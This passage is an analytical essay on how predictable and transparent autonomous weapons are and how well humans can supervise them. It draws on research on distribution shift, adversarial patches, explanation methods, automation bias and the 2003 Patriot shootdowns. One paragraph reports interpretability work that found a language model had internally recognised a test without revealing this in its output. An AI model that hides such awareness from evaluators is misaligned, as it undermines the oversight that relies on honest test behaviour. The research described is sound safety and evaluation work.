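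A second check can prevent many false alarms if it is independent of the first. If the weapon attacks only when two recognisers agree, each with the same error rates and with unrelated mistakes, about 91% of its alarms in the region will be correct. Using the same network twice is not an independent check, because a network that mistakes a harvester for a target will probably do so again on a second look. Checks by a camera and a radar are closer to independent.

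Someone who knows the base rate can do this calculation before launch, so a low figure is not in itself unpredictable. But base rates in a war are uncertain and can change quickly. If refugees fill the road near the front and only one vehicle in fifty is now a target, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 96% to 67%, even though the weapon hasn't changed, and its operators may get no warning.

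Scoring a weapon's predictability is difficult because a useful score would have to apply to a particular kind of place at a particular time. The ICRC likewise holds that predictability is not a property of the technical design alone. Holland Michel's study recommends standardised metrics for grading predictability, according to the summary in *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*. *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's announcement of the study, acknowledges that it is unclear how anyone could measure or enforce appropriate thresholds.

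### What happens when conditions change

The calculation assumed that the two 99% figures stay fixed, but they hold only for images similar to those the developers used to measure them. A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a learned system and the situations it meets in use, such as snow instead of grass. Software can look for such shifts during a mission, which is the subject of *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), but predicting how the weapon will behave requires somebody to know about them before launch.

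Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much a network's accuracy can fall in unfamiliar scenes. Shaya trained the network to identify civilian vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which are made from radar echoes and can be taken by day or night and in any weather. The images came from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a public collection that covers 40 types of vehicle, and those used for training showed vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. The network named the right type in 96.8% of images held back from training that showed the same two scenes. In factory, urban and woodland scenes, its accuracy was 22.8%, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

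Shaya then blanked out parts of the images to see what the networks relied on. A network given only the background still identified 75.6% of the vehicles correctly in the familiar scenes, but only 6.9% in the new scenes. A network given only the vehicle identified 30.8% correctly in the new scenes, more than the network given the whole image, so including the background lowered accuracy there. But the background can't be the main cause of the fall in accuracy, because accuracy stayed very low without it.

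The same thing can happen with military vehicles. Shaya's network scored 99.1% on MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten vehicle types. When Shaya blanked out everything except a narrow frame around the edge of each image, a network still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. Given only the vehicle, a network scored 98.5%. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a score of 99% how much a network relies on the vehicle and how much on the ground around it.

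Some of these losses are foreseeable. Shaya also varied the radar's downward angle while keeping the amount of data constant. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest angle in the network's data was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a physical reason is that even a small change of angle may alter which parts of a vehicle reflect radar most strongly. Crews usually know their radar's angle, so Shaya suggests comparing it with the angles in the data and passing the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. This check provides the kind of foresight that premise 2 requires.

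Foreseeing failure becomes harder when the gap affects only some types of vehicle. In a further test at a 45-degree gap, the training data included images at the new angle for only 30 of the 40 types. Accuracy on those 30 was 68.6%, so the network would have seemed to work reasonably well. Accuracy on the remaining ten was 9.0%, and the network labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 types. It had no option to label an image "unknown". A weapon with this flaw could misidentify an unfamiliar civilian truck as a familiar military one.

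Ordinary cameras have similar problems. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards labelling an object correctly and placing a box accurately around it. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles under branches, netting or multi-spectral camouflage. Most of the photographs were ground-level close-ups in which the vehicles generally remained easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

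Stein and colleagues then used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to a quarter of the training data. This raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without harming performance on the others. But the generator had learned little about multi-spectral camouflage, and the score for that type fell from 75.4 to 70.9. It recovered only after the researchers adjusted the generator with real examples. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, similarly used synthetic images to prepare aerial vehicle detectors for new regions, and improved on ordinary training by 4 to 23%. Developers can recover part of the lost performance this way if they anticipated the change that caused the loss.

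Data from one setting can also make a detector worse in another. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, but the best average precision on aerial footage was 18.7 out of 100. Further training on civilian drone images from China raised the best aerial score to 27.1 but lowered the best ground-level score from 29.7 to 21.9. Some of the low scores are due to strict marking, since a box drawn around a tank could count as a miss if it left out the gun barrel.

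Conditions can vary widely even within one war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose image classifier on 289 images of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The researchers link the difference to video quality. The sample is small, but an average over all three videos would have hidden that the classifier got most images from the second video wrong.

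Choosing the system that performs best in familiar conditions, or one with a larger network, does not reliably preserve accuracy in new conditions. *SULAND v2* (2026), which compares detectors that look for landmines from drones and ground robots, reports that the ranking of the detectors changed in new conditions and that larger versions did not consistently retain more accuracy.

These numbers come from research systems, not weapons in service, and Liezenga and colleagues deliberately used detectors that had not been trained on their military images. Armed forces with more data should do better. But for weapons in service too, a good score in familiar conditions is probably little guide to performance in unfamiliar ones. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly warns that opaque AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

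When UNIDIR announced its later report on data, it quoted Holland Michel as saying that autonomous systems fail in ways that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" seems too strong. Shaya's angle test shows that developers can measure how performance declines along one dimension, and a unit can then stay within the measured range. But developers have to think of the dimension first, and they can't collect data for every combination of season, terrain, angle, damage and camouflage. So people can foresee some of a learned recogniser's failures, but they can be fairly sure they have missed others.

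### When the enemy chooses the conditions

An enemy, unlike the weather, can look for the network's weaknesses, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable the network will be in combat. If a recogniser fails on only one arrangement in a thousand, an enemy who finds that arrangement can use it every time.

Armies have long used camouflage and decoys to fool human observers. Learned systems can also be fooled by patterns that mean nothing to a person but strongly affect a network's scores, like the images of static in Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's 2015 demonstration. Researchers call a printed version an adversarial patch. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) examines whether patches designed on a computer still work in the physical world, where viewpoint, scale and light vary. Those variations also make deception harder, so a patch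 that works on a screen may not work on a real vehicle seen from a moving drone.

If an enemy hides a tank from the recogniser, the weapon misses a target, which is a military loss but usually harms no bystanders. Making other objects resemble targets is more dangerous to bystanders because the weapon may attack those objects. Attacking an inflatable tank in an empty field only wastes a munition, but if the decoy is beside an occupied house, the attack could kill the people inside.

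Decoys also invalidate the base-rate calculation, because the 99% figure for non-targets came from ordinary objects and an enemy designs decoys to be different from those. A unit can prepare for decoys it has already encountered, but against a new one it can rely on little except the limits it set before launch and its ability to stop the attack.

### Learning during use

Developers normally fix a network's weights before use, but they could let the software keep adjusting them in the field to help the weapon adapt to changing conditions.

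Foresight is much harder when a weapon keeps learning after it is fielded. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* argues that predicting what a learning machine will do requires knowing what it has learned, and that even careful designers cannot control or predict what it will encounter after they release it. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, lists learning after fielding among the features that make the normal sequence of tests inadequate for autonomous systems. Those tests examine one version of the software, and the version that carries out the attack may be different. Moyes calls it "straightforwardly unacceptable" for a system to change its own description of a target after activation, because the user could not have explained that description beforehand.

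The objection is strongest when the learning affects the choice of target. A drone that adjusts its steering to a damaged wing or an unusual wind may fly less predictably for a while, but it will still attack the same kinds of objects. As a middle course, developers could let the weapon learn only new reasons to hold fire. It would then attack only objects that the original, tested version would also have accepted as targets. This safeguard is incomplete, because a weapon that passes over one object can still use its munition on another.

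Armed forces can also separate learning from use. Drones record what they encounter, developers retrain the network between missions, and the new version undergoes its own tests before flying with fixed weights. Foresight remains possible, but the drones adapt more slowly. If the enemy adopts a new kind of netting, for example, the network will keep making the same mistakes until the next version arrives.

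Frequent updates can make a weapon harder to predict, because knowledge about the old version may not apply to the new one. A retrained network that no longer mistakes harvesters for armoured vehicles might start mistaking fuel trucks for them. Operators who have just learned one set of weaknesses then have to learn another, so more frequent updates can leave them with less experience of the version they are supervising.

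### Predictable to the user and to the enemy

Predictability may also be a military disadvantage. According to *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign website, designers make these weapons unpredictable on purpose, to give them an advantage over enemy systems. The campaigners present this as a danger, but a military planner could cite it against premise 2, arguing that if the user can predict the weapon, the enemy may be able to as well, and will dodge or ambush it.

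But an enemy trying to dodge a drone has to predict its route and time of arrival, while the user needs to predict which objects it might attack, within what area and until when. The drone could choose its route, height and timing at random from many options that all keep it inside the permitted area and time. Nobody, including its designers, could then say where it would be at noon. The limits on what it might hit would be the same on every route, so the user could still predict those, just as people can predict the result of the Go program's game without predicting its moves.

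This reply works well for movement but less well for recognition. To know where the recogniser fails, a user needs a list of its weak spots, and an enemy could use the same list to design decoys. The user can try to keep the list secret, but enemies can recover crashed drones, and Ukrainian specialists already examine the Russian drones they intercept. Secrecy is also difficult within the user's own forces, because the people who supervise the weapon need the list, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

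Enemies can also exploit fixed limits. If they discover that a drone never attacks within 300 metres of a hospital, they may park their vehicles inside that zone. Armies whose soldiers respect hospitals already face this problem, and few people would conclude that those soldiers should be less predictable about sparing hospitals.

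## Transparency: seeing what the weapon is doing and why

If a network has an unforeseen weak spot, the operator can regain control only by noticing the failure as it happens. Premise 3 is that people can do this. It depends on transparency, which is how well a given person can see what a system is doing and why, in time to use that knowledge. A weapon can be transparent to one person and not to another, because they need different information and have different amounts of time.

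### Who needs to see what, and when

| Person | Time available | What the person needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds | What the weapon is about to attack, and any sign that it is wrong |
| Commander | Hours or days before a mission | What triggers an attack, and where the weapon performs badly |
| Tester | Months | Which features of an image change the network's scores |
| Investigator | Weeks or months after an attack | What the sensors recorded, which software version ran, and who gave which orders |
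| Another state | Minutes in a crisis, years in arms control | Whether an attack was deliberate, and what the weapon can do |

The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so the people who launched it could not monitor its flight. Investigators learned a good deal from the wreckage, but too late to prevent the deaths.

People also use "transparency" to mean explanation, record-keeping or openness to the public, but a weapon can have any of these while its operator sees nothing useful. An explanation gives reasons for an output, but even a fluent account of why an object counts as armour may not help the operator. An operator who sees clear video of a munition turning towards a combine harvester can tell that something is wrong without being given reasons. A drone can record every score on a memory chip for investigators and send none of them to the ground. An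 army could publish a network's code and weights without helping the operator, or keep the design secret and still provide an excellent screen.

Other states are probably the hardest audience to satisfy. If Scharre's hypothetical drone attacked a radar across a border by mistake, the government that launched it might want to prove that the attack was unintended. The drone's logs could provide that proof, but the rival state would have to believe that nobody had altered them, and handing them over might reveal the drone's weaknesses.

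### Status and confidence displays

A basic status display shows the weapon's position, the object it is tracking, the time to impact and the munitions left. It can reveal some failures without explaining the weapon's decisions. If a commander expects about five armoured vehicles in an area and the screen shows forty within ten minutes, something is probably wrong, even if the cause is unknown. The display is less helpful against a single wrong attack. It can also mislead when jamming cuts the link and the last picture stays on the screen, so it should show how old its information is. It helps only if someone acts on what it shows, and at Knight Capital nobody acted on the warning e-mails.

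Designers can add the network's score, such as "armour 0.93". An operator will naturally read this as a 93% chance that the object is armour. That reading is right only if the scores are calibrated, which means that about 93% of the objects with a score near 0.93 really are armour. Developers can check this on held-back images and adjust the scores to fit. But the adjustment holds only for the base rate in those images. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability, and when the base rate changes,

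correct odds = displayed odds × (odds of a target here ÷ odds of a target in the developers' images)

Suppose the developers calibrated the scores on the road from the earlier example, where one vehicle in five is a target. A score of 0.93 there means odds of about 13 to 1 that the vehicle is a target. In the wider region, where one vehicle in a thousand is a target, the correct odds are about 0.05 to 1, or a probability of about 5%, but the screen would still show 0.93. The formula assumes that targets and other vehicles look the same in both places. If they don't, nobody can work out the correct probability from the score alone.

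A classifier can also give a high score to an object it has no category for. Most classifiers divide a total score of 1 among their categories, so a network with no category for harvesters must split the whole score among the others. If a harvester scores highly as "armour", that may mean only that it resembles armour more than a truck.

Experiments on whether such figures help people have had mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people ten visual puzzles each, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. People working alone solved 24.6% of them, and groups with different kinds of AI help solved 53.5 to 60.5%. The group that saw the AI's probability for every possible answer did best and corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, but the differences between the kinds of help were not statistically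 significant. In a second experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw probabilities did no better (47.0% correct) than those who saw only the AI's answer (48.5%).

### Maps of the pixels that mattered

A saliency map, or heatmap, colours the parts of an image that most affected a network's score. One way to make it is occlusion. A program covers a small square of the image with grey, runs the network again and records how far the score falls:

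importance of the square = score for the full image − score with the square covered

It then moves the square and repeats this until it has covered the whole image. If covering the turret lowers the score for "tank" from 0.93 to 0.40, the turret gets an importance of 0.53. A faster method uses the same calculus as model training to calculate how the score would change with each pixel instead of each weight.

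Such a map can expose a serious fault. If the bright area lies on the churned mud around a tank, a tester knows that the network relies on the mud. But if the network mistakes a harvester for a tank, the bright area will probably lie on the harvester, where a person would also look. The map shows which pixels were important, but not how the network interpreted them. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, recounts an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog look much alike, although one marks the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other marks the evidence for a transverse flute.

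Occlusion can also miss important features. If either the turret or the tracks alone would produce a high score, covering only one of them leaves the score high, so the map shows both as unimportant.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but quite often they made no difference or did harm. They helped more often when people judged the AI, for example by predicting its output or finding its biases, than when people judged the image with the AI's help. The benefits usually appeared when the AI was wrong if people were judging the AI, and when it was right if they were judging the image. A tester's work resembles judging the AI. An operator deciding whether an object is really a tank is judging the image, but needs help most when the AI is wrong.

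A heatmap may also misrepresent the network. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by simulating an AI that sorted graphs into two classes according to one stretch of the curve, so they knew which stretch a correct heatmap should mark. They split 200 people into four groups and gave each group heatmaps that overlapped with the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more. People with the 70% and 55% maps predicted less accurately than those with fully correct ones, while the result for 85% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct maps, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance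 only when the maps were fully correct, so those with flawed maps could not reliably tell that they had misunderstood.

Uninformative maps can leave people less able to predict an image classifier's decisions than having no maps. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), some participants learned about a classifier from maps that marked the eye-catching parts of each picture, regardless of which parts the classifier had used. They predicted its decisions less well than people who had no maps.

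### Examples from the data

Software can also show the operator training images that the network treats as similar to the current image. It compares the numbers that one of the network's last layers produces for the current image with those for each stored image, then displays the closest matches.

The closest matches give the operator something to check. If the camera shows a harvester and the three closest matches are tanks, the operator may see the difference at once. In a blurry picture taken from far away, the difference may be much harder to see, and the matches could then make a false alarm more convincing. The method always finds a closest match, even if nothing in the data is similar.

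In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of explaining an AI's classifications, examples and saliency maps, on ordinary images and on images that tend to fool classifiers. Both helped people catch the AI's errors. The maps helped more, and the benefits were not additive when people had both. Participants had to predict the AI's classifications, so the result fits Müller's finding that maps are more useful for judging an AI than for judging an image. Folke and colleagues had earlier found that people tend to assume an AI reaches decisions the way they do. An operator who makes that assumption will not expect a network to confuse two vehicles that look quite different to a person.

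### Written explanations

Language models can now write a plausible reason for almost any classification. Such explanations helped people in Cohen and colleagues' logic experiment. Those who read them answered 72.5% of the questions correctly and were the only group to do better than the AI alone. They corrected 47.5% of its errors, still less than half, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answers.

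On the visual puzzles, people with written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance. A smaller experiment with 27 people separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after also seeing a text or heatmap explanation. But the explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

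The difference between the tasks may come from how easily people can check the explanation. Müller cites a review by Fok and Weld, who suggest that explanations help only as far as people can use them to verify the AI's answer. A reader can check a logical argument line by line and find the mistake. A sentence such as "the object has tracks and a turret" helps only if the picture is clear enough to show whether it has them, in which case the operator could have looked at the picture without the sentence. Recognising a vehicle is probably more like the visual puzzles than the logic questions.

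In the largest of these recent experiments, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Some participants saw only an AI's prediction, while others also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations again did not measurably change how often people were right. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often, and much of the increase with explanations came from cases where the AI was wrong. Marusich, who works at the US Army's research laboratory, found in an earlier experiment that information about the AI's uncertainty improved decisions.

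The same explanation can mislead some people more than others. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first answer and was wrong. When the AI gave a written explanation, people without experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. When it gave a bar chart instead, the experienced group switched 59.0% of the time.

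Some evidence from medicine suggests that explanations can help people judge an AI's advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which clinicians who saw explanations were better at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice than clinicians who did not. Eleven of the 57 studies reported that people's trust matched the AI's competence. Three of those eleven also found some over-reliance or related bias, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or people were short of time.

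None of these experiments tested operators using a weapon's display, and operators who know their weapon well might do better. But they would also have less time. If twenty munitions each report a possible target every two minutes, one operator receives a report every six seconds on average. Reading a ten-second explanation for all twenty would take 200 seconds, but the next twenty reports would arrive within 120. Marusich and colleagues started timing their participants' decisions only after the whole text had appeared, so their measurements left out part of the time an explanation adds.

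### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study the network itself. Its layers consist of units, often called neurons, that each produce one number for a given image. Researchers run thousands of images through the network and look at those that give a unit its highest values. If these images show gun barrels, they might conclude that the unit detects gun barrels. To test this, they set the unit's value to zero and see whether the score for "tank" falls.

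The conclusion can still be wrong or incomplete. A unit that responds most strongly to gun barrels may also respond, more weakly, to the long pipe a harvester uses to unload grain, and a researcher who looks only at the strongest responses will miss this.

Some units in neural networks have looked impossible to interpret, such as a well-known one in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units, and began fitting second models to separate the concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argues that these researchers mostly misread the networks. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to an old image classifier called InceptionV1. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret before the changes, and 99 to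 100% were afterwards. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis.

This is encouraging for weapons, because they also use image networks to recognise targets. Cammarata found that units in smaller networks covered broader categories, with one unit responding to many kinds of car, for example. A network small enough to run on a cheap drone's computer might similarly have one unit for all large tracked vehicles, including farm machinery. A tester who found such a unit would know to test the network on harvesters before the drone's first mission.

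Much of the recent research concerns language models instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a language model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model converts a list of internal numbers into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The researchers adjust both copies to make the rebuilt numbers match the originals more closely. This favours informative descriptions but does not directly reward accurate ones. The researchers used the tool to examine Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model had internally identified a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. They checked these findings with independent methods.

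Researchers have found it difficult to explain fully how such models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers have shifted from that goal to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text are useful enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. Google DeepMind's researchers had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

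Only part of this applies to a weapon's recogniser. Lindsey is concerned that newer language models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read the written reasoning may miss problems. A recogniser produces no written reasoning at all. The text tool does not transfer directly either, because it relies on copies of the model to write the descriptions, and a recogniser cannot write. However, a recogniser is far smaller than a leading language model and does a much narrower job, so its units should be easier to study. Even with a complete list of what each unit detects, a commander could not predict which objects will set off an alarm, because the score depends on combinations of units, and an unfamiliar object can produce a combination that nobody has examined.

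### Whether the law should require explanation

Accountability is one reason to require transparency by law. According to Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, people who cannot understand or explain how a weapon works will find it harder to predict particular outcomes and to hold anyone responsible for them. Civil law already requires some automated data processing to be explicable, including to people harmed by a decision. The group argues that a similar rule for weapons would prohibit some kinds of system, give reviewers grounds to examine others during development, and help courts judge how armed forces used them.

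*Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) made a more practical case for explanation, at a time when the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding a large programme on the subject. Operators could study a weapon's explanations in simulations before deciding which tasks to give it, and supervisors could spot early mistakes in its choice of target. Developers could even program it to attack only if its explanation met certain criteria. That safeguard would be weak if the same faulty recognition produced both the attack and the explanation, since a network that mistakes a harvester for a tank could also cite a nonexistent turret as its reason.

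Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, accepts that explanations help the people who design weapons and find their faults, but argues that they are far less relevant to those who deploy them. Many existing autonomous weapons contain no AI to explain. If nobody supervises a weapon, nobody can read its explanations during the mission, and a list made beforehand of everything that might influence its decisions would be either incomplete or too long to use. A supervisor could read explanations during the mission, but short ones may leave out the factor that matters, and full ones take too long to read in combat. Wood also fears that armed forces would treat explainability as a "check box" and put people in charge of weapons they barely know.

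Wood thinks the people in charge need to be able to predict when the weapon will misbehave. He compares them to a combat dog's handler, who can't see into the dog's mind but knows from long experience with it when it is likely to act unpredictably, perhaps better than an animal psychologist would.

The comparison has limits, because a handler may work with one dog for years, whereas a loitering munition explodes on its first attack. Experience with one munition applies to others with the same software, but an update can make it outdated. Wood also assumes that developers act in good faith and set their weapons to hold fire in doubtful cases, but a legal requirement is partly meant for developers who do not.

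Wood and Article 36 both want users to know how a weapon will behave in given conditions, and neither asks them to understand its code. They differ over weapons that have performed well in tests but that nobody can explain. Wood would allow armed forces to use such a weapon if its handlers can reliably predict its behaviour, while Article 36's rule might prohibit it.

Wood's position assumes that tested performance can justify trust without an explanation. On this view, a soldier who knows when a weapon works and when it doesn't can use it responsibly without knowing why. The main reply is that past performance cannot reveal a new kind of failure. Shaya's network scored high in familiar scenes, and that score gave no sign of how badly it would do elsewhere. Blanking out the vehicles did give some warning, because a network given only the background still identified most of them. A tester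 could have discovered this without any images from a new region.

But the warning was incomplete, because accuracy in the new scenes stayed very low even without the background. Explanation methods can therefore reveal some weaknesses before they cause a failure, but finding nothing suspicious does not show that a network is safe to use.

This is a stronger argument for requiring developers to study their networks this way than for requiring explanations on an operator's screen. To avoid Wood's check box, a rule could require developers to show, with the kind of test Baer and colleagues ran, that the people who will test or supervise a weapon predict its errors better with the explanation than without it.

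## Whether trained operators can step in when it matters

An operator with a clear display can still notice a failure too late, or notice it and do nothing. Premise 4 is that operators have had the right training and can act in practice. Supervising an autonomous weapon means watching it work correctly for long periods, then stopping it within seconds when it fails. Psychologists have studied this kind of job since the 1940s, mostly with pilots, drivers and students, and have found that people do it badly.

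### Why supervision is hard

Attention fades when there is little to notice. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step per second and press a key at the occasional double-length step. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005), they missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did.

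A reliable machine also gives people less reason to check it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave people two tasks to do by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults. People caught roughly a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and roughly four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to monitor the system caught nearly all of them.

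People who only watch an automated system also lose situation awareness, their knowledge of what is going on, what it means and what will probably happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions for a car with different amounts of computer help, and then the computer failed. People who had left every decision to the computer took longer to make the next decision themselves. They had perceived the information on the screen as well as the others, but understood it less well.

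Skills also decay, some faster than others. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still handle the controls, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A weapon operator is similarly unlikely to forget how to press a halt button, but needs more practice to judge when to press it.

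The last problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. It leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simple simulator with instruments they knew were fully reliable, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid advised something the instruments contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

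### How long people need to take over

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control from an automated car. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone, and faster if they had already taken over in the same experiment. In a study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers who were under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

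Drivers take longer to regain steady control than to touch the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), they needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. The drone in the earlier example attacks every five seconds, so a delay of 2.7 seconds would limit the harm to one wrong attack, while a delay of 35 seconds would let the drone use all six munitions.

Most of these studies timed drivers from the start of an alarm signalling them to take over. A drone that mistakes a harvester for a tank may give no alarm, because its software hasn't detected a problem. The average of 2.7 seconds is therefore closest to the time an operator needs to press a halt button after someone else has noticed the failure.

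Operators may fail to regain control even with an alarm and several minutes to act. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. According to the French accident investigators' final report (2012), the co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable airspeed readings there. They knew at once that they had control but did not work out what the aircraft was doing.

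### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US air defence system that fires interceptor missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort an interceptor in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit by mistake. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. The army came to trust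 the system, then assigned less experienced crews to it and gave them less training. Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, without effect.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of other air traffic. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's two airmen.

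The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered many types from around the world. It also found that the crew were fully trained, but that their operator training had focused on generic threats and not on those in Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

Commanders then added a safeguard by keeping launchers on standby while the batteries stayed in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until someone had checked the target again. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed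 its pilot.

An army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft, and says both crews did what the army had taught them. The officer either did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in, so the order meant to give people a second look removed the last barrier to firing.

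The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. With so few real targets, even a very low misclassification rate can make a large share of the alarms false, as in the base-rate example. The board also found that the army had taught operators to trust the software.

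General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The army's inquiry criticised operator training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley adds that crews taught this way become brittle in the same way as the software, because both can handle only the situations they were prepared for.

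The army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen the courses much, and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reports that similar incidents kept happening in tests when events did not follow the script. He concludes that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation".

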